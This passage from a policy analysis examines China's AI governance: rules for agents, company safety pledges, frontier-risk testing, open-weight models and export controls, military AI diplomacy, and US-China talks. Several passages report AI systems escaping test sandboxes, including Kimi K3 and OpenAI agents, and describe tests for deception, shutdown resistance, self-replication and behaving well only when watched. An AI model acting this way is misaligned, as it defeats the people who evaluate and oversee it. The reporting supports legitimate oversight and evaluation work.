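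That is one company's policy, not American law. Zhao points out that Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators is also only a proposal. He thinks it differs from China's rules in who gets access and when, because an outside evaluator would work inside a lab throughout a model's development.

A general AI law could close the gap, but progress has been slow. The government announced plans for one in June 2023. Two groups of Chinese scholars then drafted their own versions, both with provisions on frontier safety, special requirements for AI systems above a certain size, and exemptions for open-source AI. In July 2024 an official of the national legislature signalled that he would rather use existing rules flexibly. In August 2026 Reuters paraphrased the foreign ministry's Sun Xiaobo as telling a United Nations meeting that China was "accelerating research" into broader legislation. That the law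 was still being researched three years after it was announced suggests that the leadership does not consider it urgent, though legislatures often take that long over technical subjects.

### The rules for agents

Chinese regulators have come closest to binding rules on loss of control in their work on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the agencies told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. They also said that users should know about the decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

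The three agencies listed "operational loss of control" alongside poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and security holes. The word "operational" suggests an agent that malfunctions while doing its job, for example by deleting a company's files. People can worry about that without believing in superintelligence. But the remedies for the two risks overlap. A company that can reliably interrupt an office agent has learned something about interrupting a more dangerous system, unless that system can hide what it is doing.

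An appendix to Framework 3.0 sets out practical measures for managing AI agents, which OhmyNews compares to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its high-risk actions, and its owner revokes its credentials when it is taken out of service. In July 2026 TC260 also published a practice guide on using agents securely, and in September it opened a consultation on a guide to developing them. Both guides are advisory.

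The mandatory national standard on agent safety would change more. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said it would be the first of its kind in the world. It is still being drafted, so it is unclear whether it will deal mainly with leaked passwords or also require companies to test for deception and resistance to shutdown. Officials are aware of the more dramatic cases, however. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

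### What companies have promised

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China announced that 17 companies had agreed to its "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments". Most major Chinese developers signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu (now usually called Z.AI). They promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" and more research on frontier safety, including on agents and AI that controls robots. Concordia AI found the implementation unclear and noted that the commitments set no timelines. The companies gave up little by signing, so the commitments are weak evidence of how seriously they take AI risk.

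Zhipu had made a more demanding promise that May, when it joined 15 other companies from around the world in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. No international body enforces these commitments, but they are specific enough for outsiders to check.

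The heads of Chinese AI companies can sound as worried as their American counterparts. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan compared AGI's potential to cause human extinction to that of nuclear bombs. The chief executive of Moonshot mentioned the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". In August 2026 researchers said that a Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it.

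### Testing for dangerous capabilities

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI offered Chinese companies a more detailed model, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It resembles the safety policies of leading American labs. Testers look for specified dangerous abilities, with a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risks. The accompanying tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

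No model crossed a red line in the first round of tests, but the testers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The February edition of the test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), examined loss of control in more depth, including how agents can go wrong as they build up their own memories and tools, and how models behave when they have a chance to escape and copy themselves. It also proposed ways to reduce the risks, including a method for fixing more software vulnerabilities.

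This work shows that researchers with state backing take these dangers seriously enough to measure them. Concordia AI's database listed more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of 2024, and at least three government-backed institutions had published frontier safety tests. But the Shanghai framework is voluntary, and a laboratory that tests other developers' models cannot block their release.

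The companies themselves publish much less. By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety results. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven Chinese and American companies. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. The Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek had not, and neither had the American companies xAI and Meta.

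By that measure, three of five American companies passed and neither of the two Chinese companies did. The sample is too small and too old, at more than a year, to show precisely how large the gap is today. It suggests that a few American labs are unusually open about this kind of testing, but that American companies don't all publish. Anthropic's larger count suggests that the Chinese result probably doesn't just reflect which two companies the graders picked.

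A company may also run tests and keep the results to itself. Zilan Qian told Mint that Chinese AI researchers lack the American culture of evaluating a model's effects on society, which would suggest that they test less, not just that they publish less. Outsiders can run some of the missing tests when a company releases its model's weights. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, finished an assessment of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release. Such tests come too late to stop a release, and they don't cover models that a company keeps for itself.

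### Z.AI's plan for self-improving AI

Z.AI is a useful test of the rival readings because Tang Jie announced the self-improvement project and the safety spending in the same letter to employees on 11 July 2026. His strategy, which he called the "Touch High Plan", puts AGI research ahead of short-term profit. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* quotes him as writing that "anything short of the summit is failure."

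Z.AI's plan has four parts: AI that can work on very long tasks, large groups of agents that run themselves, AI that trains itself, and what Tang called "extreme safety governance". For the self-training, Tang proposed that AI systems create new knowledge by competing with one another and that a system rebuild its own code inside a secure sandbox, according to Sing Tao Headline's *智谱内部信揭Touch High战略 直指AGI是下一个高地* (2026). He told employees that safety was the part he most wanted to stress, because safeguards have to grow stronger as AI does.

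The safety money would go to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing by examining its internals. Mint's figure of billions of dollars is uncertain because the *National Business Daily* gives only "resources on the scale of ten billion" (百亿级资源), with no currency. OhmyNews takes this to mean yuan in *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, and ten billion yuan is about $1.4 billion.

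Even the lower figure, 10 billion yuan, would be a heavy burden for Z.AI. Its platform for selling access to its models was earning revenue at an annual rate of about 1.7 billion yuan in March 2026, according to Wallstreetcn, so the pledge equals nearly six years of that revenue. Z.AI would have to spend investors' money. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* reported that the company had unveiled a $4 billion share sale in Hong Kong, about a third of which would be needed to cover the pledge.

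A cooperation advocate can therefore call the pledge a potential costly signal. Interpretability is one of the few kinds of research that might expose a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being watched, and a company that saw safety purely as public relations could have made a much easier promise. Tang has also kept raising the subject. In November, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reported that Tang called self-improvement a critical path to AGI while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

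A hawk would point out that Tang wants to build self-improving AI now, with safeguards that depend partly on research his company has not yet done. His sandbox is the kind of barrier that OpenAI's agents escaped that month and Kimi K3 got past in August. The pledge also reached investors around the time of the share sale, when ambitious plans and reassurances were both good for business, and it costs the company nothing until it spends the money.

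Tang's goal for the safety research is also uncertain. He wrote that he would build human ethics, social norms and state law into a model's basic values instead of relying on safety features added after it is finished. In OhmyNews' account, AI should work for human welfare and be loyal to the laws of the state. Interpretability would help Z.AI check a model for hidden aims, but it would equally help it check for political obedience. Both goals require much of the same research, so large spending on it would be better evidence that Z.AI wants to control its models than that it fears catastrophe.

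American labs also combine racing with safety research, so the state's response is better evidence about China than Tang's letter. Tang founded Z.AI with state backing, and he says its founding principle was that AI should serve national strategic purposes. Two months after his letter, TC260 warned that self-improvement might outpace human control, but the binding rules give regulators no clear occasion to examine the project until Z.AI offers the result to the public. The only explicit promise to stop is one Z.AI made in Seoul under the name Zhipu, and press accounts of Tang's letter mention no threshold at which it would apply.

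## China's tolerance of open-weight frontier models

Hawks often cite China's open-weight models as evidence that Beijing is not very worried about AI. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI publish the weights (trained parameters) of some of their most powerful models, and the government lets them. The hawks' inference runs as follows:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them.
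2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. A government that feared an AI catastrophe would therefore restrict the publication of powerful models.
4. Beijing does not restrict it, so Beijing does not fear a catastrophe.

The Diplomat's *Is China Waking up to the Dangers of AI?* (2024) made an early version of this argument. It said the Third Plenum's clause on AI, which it read as a warning about rogue AI, was hard to square with letting powerful models reach anyone with a server. The clause did not mention rogue AI. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (July 2026), Graham Webster argued more carefully that Beijing can limit open releases, so the fact that it hasn't suggests officials are not concerned *enough* about the security risks to block them. His conclusion is about how much priority officials give those risks, and it leaves open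 what they believe about them.

The argument's first step is correct. A company can delete a model's weights from its own site, but copies will remain elsewhere, many on foreign servers that Chinese police cannot switch off.

The second step is mostly correct. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them on their own machines and change the settings. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, they write, found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Developers can make misuse harder by keeping material on cyberattacks out of a model's training, because teaching a model a missing skill usually takes more work than stopping it from refusing requests. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this approach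 balances cost and effectiveness well but that no method eliminates the risk.

The third step is more doubtful, because a government could fear future AI systems and still think today's open models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.

### How far the open models trail

Chinese labs supply practically all of the world's up-to-date open models, according to Transpacifica, where Webster called Z.AI's GLM-5.2 the best of them by some measures. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reported that within a day it became the first Chinese model to overtake Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August.

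Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Neither figure measures the gap in every dangerous skill, since an open model can nearly match closed ones at writing code but be much further behind in biology. Comparisons of released models can also make the gap look smaller than it is, because they leave out any models that American labs have not released.

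Even so, a gap of a few months between closed and open models gives defenders little time. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. If open models are about four months behind, hackers should be able to download something comparable by about the end of summer. Z.AI claimed in August to have matched Mythos, though its claim about its own model is weak evidence.

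Beijing's attitude to Mythos makes its tolerance of open-weight models harder to explain. In September, Chen Yixin named Mythos as a threat to critical infrastructure. An official who agrees with him can't easily say that open models of similar strength would be harmless, but could say that open models are not yet that strong, or that Chinese defenders need them too.

### Signs of restriction in 2026

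The fourth step described Chinese policy fairly well until the summer of 2026 but is now only partly true. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. Webster thought such talks would make sense as a first step towards limits, but were far from conclusive evidence that limits would follow.

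On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three thresholds, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines in detail:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached this level, and the largest used about a fifth as much.
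- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did as of October, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the global top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The second threshold will soon cover many more models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

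The draft would also ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A ministry spokesperson said such technology could threaten "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors obtained it, as translated in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. In the Chinese text, the spokesperson also called for countries to deal jointly with the risks of AI proliferation and loss of control. This is some of the clearest official language linking AI exports to catastrophe.

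But the ministry largely exempted open models. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and a company that wanted to publish the weights of a restricted model could get an automatic licence. Not all the details of these licences are available, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Until the ministries finish the rules, companies must register exports of the listed technologies. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases, according to a state broadcaster's social media account relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The controls were still a proposal when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them on 3 December.

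Two details suggest that the drafters were not mainly thinking about catastrophe. The ministry would automatically license companies that run a restricted model on their own servers abroad, and it explained that the risk there is relatively controllable. But it would also automatically license companies that publish the weights, even though they then have no control over how the model is used. The ministry also said, in its published answers about the draft, that it would take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced. That rule makes much more sense for protecting a commercial lead than for preventing a disaster, because a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a better model is released.

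ChinaTalk views the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on cyber tools as mainly protecting state security. It adds that Xi does not separate the two, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing is showing that it could close off its open models but is not doing so. That seems about right as a description of the draft's immediate effect.

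Other official signals are mixed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Xi encouraged open source in his July speech, while the planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems and a standards body began drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. TC260's framework warns about the abuse of open models, but it is only guidance. NDTV reports that Chinese standards envisage outside evaluators and security researchers testing and auditing open models. Such testing could find a dangerous ability but would not by itself keep the weights private.

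Some companies have gone further than the rules require. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm".

Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, though Webster had noted that Alibaba was already keeping its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba added security measures to Qwen4-Max amid worries about open models and hacking. But Alibaba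 also sells access to the model, and customers who could download the weights would have less reason to pay. In December it published the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Concern about either danger or revenue could explain why Alibaba kept its strongest model closed and opened a weaker one.

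### Why Beijing might allow open weights

Unconcern is one explanation for Beijing's tolerance. There are at least four others, and they predict different things as models improve.

Officials may think that current models are not yet too dangerous to publish. If so, restrictions should arrive one ability at a time, starting with those that look most dangerous, and should apply even to models with little commercial value. The cuts to cyber abilities fit this explanation well. A similar response to biological abilities would be stronger evidence for it, because China has less commercial reason to guard those.

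Openness also wins users and influence abroad. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often talks with officials, wrote in September 2025 that China should seize market space in other countries "at the lowest possible cost, even at a loss if necessary". His *China's AI Strategy* compares releasing open models to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside. The strategy has had some success, as developers in Japan and Singapore have built prominent national models on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. If this explains Beijing's tolerance, we would expect it to allow open releases while they are winning users, then become more selective about who gets access once those users depend on Chinese models, perhaps favouring friendly countries. Its decisions would depend much more on who wanted a model than on how dangerous the model was.

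A third explanation is China's shortage of advanced chips. A Chinese company that publishes its weights lets foreign users run the model on their own hardware, and foreign developers improve it at their own expense. June Yoon of the *Financial Times* made this argument in March 2025, in *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*. She added that Chinese companies might later restrict access to protect their intellectual property and earn more money. If this explanation is right, openness should decline as China gets more chips, whether or not models become more dangerous. American export controls may therefore be helping to keep Chinese models open, which would be a problem for hawks who support the controls and fear open weights.

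Officials may also think that open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. The lack of restrictions that worries hawks made the model useful here. An official persuaded by this argument would keep models open as they improve, but might give defenders a head start. Z.AI did something like this when it warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a software company can often fix a flaw in days while a new vaccine takes much longer.

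These explanations can all be partly true, and different ministries may favour different ones. They also make a future restriction harder to interpret. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing loosens control over technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. If this is right, China would probably restrict its best models as they approached the American frontier, even if nobody in the Politburo feared a catastrophe. A restriction on dangerous models would be much better evidence of fear if it covered models that were no longer leading and applied inside China as well as to exports.

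### The same test applied to the United States

Open weights are also legal in the United States, so if tolerating them proves that China's leadership doesn't fear catastrophe, it proves the same about the US government. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced a coalition in March 2026 to develop open frontier models.

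Inferring from a government's tolerance of open-weight models that its leader doesn't fear catastrophic AI risk may be roughly right for Trump, who has played down the danger in public. Such tolerance is a sign that a government has not put catastrophic risk ahead of growth and competition, but it doesn't show that Beijing cares less about the risk than Washington does.

Webster notes in a footnote that American companies keep their best models closed, so Washington has not had to decide whether to let them publish the weights. The footnote adds that American export controls on Anthropic's models suggest the government might intervene. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5. By 6 July the department had withdrawn its export order on the company's models, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre. American officials were willing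 to restrict even a closed model, at least briefly, though this doesn't show that they feared a catastrophe.

Beijing's tolerance is still somewhat more informative than Washington's, because Beijing has faced the decision repeatedly and has tighter control over its companies. Yet it requires approval for chatbots and has no comparable requirement for publishing the weights of a powerful model. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese officials have so far treated forbidden speech as more urgent than the spread of dangerous capabilities, but much weaker evidence of what they would do with a model they thought could cause a catastrophe.

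## China's positions on military AI

China's diplomacy on military AI is useful evidence of whether its leaders would accept binding limits, because rules on military AI would limit the state itself, while rules on chatbots or open models limit companies. For years Chinese diplomats have called for human control over weapons, but they have defined the weapons they would ban so narrowly that China would give up almost nothing.

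### A ban with five conditions

Most of this diplomacy takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states restrict particular weapons by consensus. On 13 April 2018, China's delegation said it wanted a new protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only the weapons' use, so countries could still develop and build them. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

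China had set out its definition of these weapons a few days earlier, in a position paper that did not back a ban, as Lawfare noted. It repeated the definition in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which lists the basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon:

1. Lethality: it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
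3. Impossibility of termination: once it starts, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: it learns on its own and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

China suggested a treaty ban on weapons that have all five characteristics, modelled on the CCW's protocol against blinding lasers. The ban would not cover a drone that hunts soldiers without anyone approving each attack if the drone had a working off switch, attacked only people it classified as soldiers, or did not learn in the field. No sensible army would want a weapon with all five, because nobody could stop it from killing the army's own troops.

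China's standard for "acceptable" weapons sounds stricter. Humans must be able to suspend them at any time, and the weapons must comply with the laws of war. But China would let each country choose its own measures for meeting that standard. Some weapons also fit neither the "acceptable" nor the "unacceptable" category, such as one that picks its targets carefully but that nobody can recall.

In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako argues that China's definition leaves out many of the autonomous capabilities it is developing. In practice, he writes, China's position is more consistent with weapons that a human supervises and can override than with weapons that need human approval for every attack. He also notes that China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after countries agree on definitions and scope. China's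 own definition helps prevent that agreement, so it can support a treaty in principle indefinitely.

### Summits and votes

The table compares China's choices with those of the United States.

| Date | Text or vote | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The Hague summit's "Call to Action" | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| December 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | For |
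| September 2024 | Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action" | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| November 2025 | UN committee resolution urging work towards a binding instrument | Abstained | Against |
| February 2026 | A Coruña summit's "Pathways to Action" | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| October 2026 | UN committee resolution calling for negotiations | Abstained | Against |

The three summits belong to a series on responsible military AI, and none of their texts is binding. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, more than 50 countries endorsed the first text and more than 60 the second, but only 40 had endorsed the third at the time of its count. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45. Some of the reluctance in A Coruña had little to do with AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026)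 cites delegates who said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements.

China's refusal in Seoul is a little more informative than its endorsement in The Hague, because it passed up an easy way to look responsible by endorsing a non-binding text. China may have disliked some of the wording or not wanted to strengthen a process that American allies had started. In its *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's members, China called the CCW the "most appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons and asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs". Under the CCW's consensus rule, China can block any text it dislikes.

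China has kept abstaining at the UN, while the United States has moved from support to opposition. The October 2026 resolution passed with 163 votes. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was one of nine countries to abstain, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, told the newspaper that China had maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

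The CCW's review conference in November 2026 could have ended that ambiguity. A clear majority of its members backed talks on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States preferred to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines. China was among the countries that said they supported or were open to a new protocol, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article.

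Russia then spared China from having to choose between accepting a binding limit and blocking one in public. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened the text all week, until Russia refused even the word "negotiate" in the early hours of Saturday. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). China's openness may have been sincere, but an insincere government that expected a Russian veto could have acted the same way.

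### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government's published summary of the meeting included the point.

The United States had adopted this policy for its own arsenal in October 2022. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open talks on AI, and their officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. Washington therefore needed about a year of diplomacy to get a one-sentence statement about something neither government was known to want to do.

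A hawk can take the delay as a warning about how long a harder agreement would take. But China has long resisted nuclear talks with the United States, which has a much larger arsenal, and in July 2024 it suspended arms control consultations over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Xi still made the nuclear statement four months later. This suggests he was willing to treat the danger separately from the dispute over Taiwan, or at least saw some benefit in a friendly gesture to an outgoing president.

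Neither leader said what AI may do before a human decides. An AI system could still identify an incoming attack and recommend a response, leaving the leader a few minutes to accept or reject the recommendation. This may matter more over time. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards a posture in which it could launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land, which would leave less time to catch an AI system's mistake.

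### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes several of his descriptions of the agreement from the interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would leave out smaller operations.

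The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua's summary in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His sentence does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua presents it as something Xi told Trump, not something they agreed on. Xi had used nearly the same words in his July speech and again in Washington on 24 September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows.

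No joint text settles the difference, and VOA reported that the agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. American diplomats in Geneva said that week that the two presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, which gives Bessent's account some support, though from his own government. Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a military promise, or Xi may have made the promise and preferred not to publish it.

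Even on Bessent's account, the promise is vague. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that the governments must still decide which actions are "major" and how much human participation is enough. A person can be involved without having much control. Antena 3 reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there. One officer approving 1,000 strikes in turn that day would have had less than 90 seconds for each.

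The 2024 nuclear statement covers much less than the Shenzhen understanding, but it is better evidence of Chinese commitment. Beijing published the promise in its own words, so other governments can quote it back to China.

### What the army is preparing for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects AI to change how it fights. In a 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese strategists speak of "intelligentized" warfare (智能化战争), in which AI speeds up reconnaissance, planning and command and directs large numbers of unmanned weapons. They see it as the next stage after "informatized" warfare, which depends on networks and precise data.

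Speed matters a great deal in this doctrine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. According to a 2020 paper on Chinese thinking from the Stanley Center, an American foundation, humans "can only rely on" intelligent weapons to fight one another autonomously in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. The paper predates today's AI systems, but its reasoning has become more relevant as they get faster, because an army that relies on deciding first will find it hard to wait for a human.

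Chinese procurement notices show that the PLA is spending money on these ideas. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's CSET examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence firms and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but younger private companies and civilian universities also won contracts. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. This evidence is limited because the PLA does not publish its most secret contracts, and a tender shows what some office wanted to buy, which may differ from what soldiers use.

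For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read dozens of journal articles by Chinese military writers and found that the writers worried about poor data, weak testing and systems that commanders could not trust. These worries are good evidence that Chinese experts don't assume military AI will obey. They are weaker evidence of a wish for restraint, because an army that distrusts its AI can respond by paying for more reliable AI.

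### Which positions bear on catastrophe

A state can fear losing control of AI and still want AI weapons, just as it can fear nuclear accidents and still want a nuclear arsenal. Most of the positions in the table concern weapons that could kill many people unlawfully but are unlikely to cause mass death on a global scale. China's reluctance to limit these weapons is good evidence that it wants military advantage, but weak evidence about whether its leaders fear runaway AI.

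The nuclear statement is directly relevant to catastrophic risk, since a machine that started a nuclear war would cause mass death whatever its designers intended. So is the part of China's definition of unacceptable weapons that describes a machine nobody can stop and that expands its abilities beyond human expectations. This is close to what safety researchers mean by loss of control. Chinese diplomats were using this language in 2018, well before Xi did. But they used it to narrow a ban on weapons, and it would have been just as useful for that purpose if they had no fear of such a machine.

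Fast autonomous weapons might also cause a catastrophe indirectly, by turning a clash at sea or over Taiwan into a war between nuclear powers. Liao told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, so the size of this danger is hard to judge.

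Hawks think China would approach any AI negotiation as it has approached military AI. They expect it to endorse human control in general terms, define what is banned so that it gives up nothing, and let others take the blame for blocking a treaty. They think it would treat a limit on superintelligence the same way, and superintelligence would have far greater military value than a drone swarm.

Cooperation advocates answer that governments usually reject limits on weapons that help them win and accept limits on dangers that threaten them too. On this view, runaway AI resembles accidental nuclear launch, on which Xi did make a promise, rather than drones. Advocates can also point out that, as the table shows, Washington voted against the last two UN resolutions on which Beijing abstained. Anyone who infers a lack of fear from China's policy would therefore have to infer it from American policy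 too, as with open-weight models.

The advocates' distinction is sound, but it supports their case only if Chinese leaders see advanced AI mainly as a shared danger. PLA doctrine gives those leaders a strong reason to see it as a weapon. A system that plans campaigns faster than any general would be both, and Xi has not said whether he would give more weight to the danger or to the military advantage.

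Hawks have the better argument about how China negotiates. China's definition of autonomous weapons has stayed the same through years of talks, even as the weapons have changed. Chinese diplomats would probably try to write similar conditions into an agreement on advanced AI. If that agreement banned only systems that were uncontrollable, self-improving and already dangerous, a lab could keep building a system until it became dangerous, and a ban might then be too late.

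## Talks between governments and between scientists

American and Chinese officials have held formal talks on AI under two US presidents, with a gap of more than two years, but the talks have so far required little of either side. During the gap, a small group of Chinese scientists kept meeting Western colleagues and signing statements that expressed far more alarm than anything either government has said. Those statements are evidence about China's government only if its leaders listen to the scientists.

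### Geneva and the gap that followed

The first official meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. (Chhabra later joined Anthropic and testified to the Senate about chips on its behalf.) Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Each side described how it approached AI risk. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement.

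The choice of Yang suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of managing relations with Washington, though officials from its technology and internet agencies also attended.

Neither government publicly explained why no second round followed, but the American election was much of the reason. Officials were still discussing another round in August 2024, less than three months before the vote. Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, and Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). The lack of a second round is therefore weak evidence of Chinese indifference to AI risk.

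### The trade negotiators take over

In May 2026 the Chinese and US governments agreed to start a new dialogue on AI. They held its first session in the United States that September, during their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the delegations.

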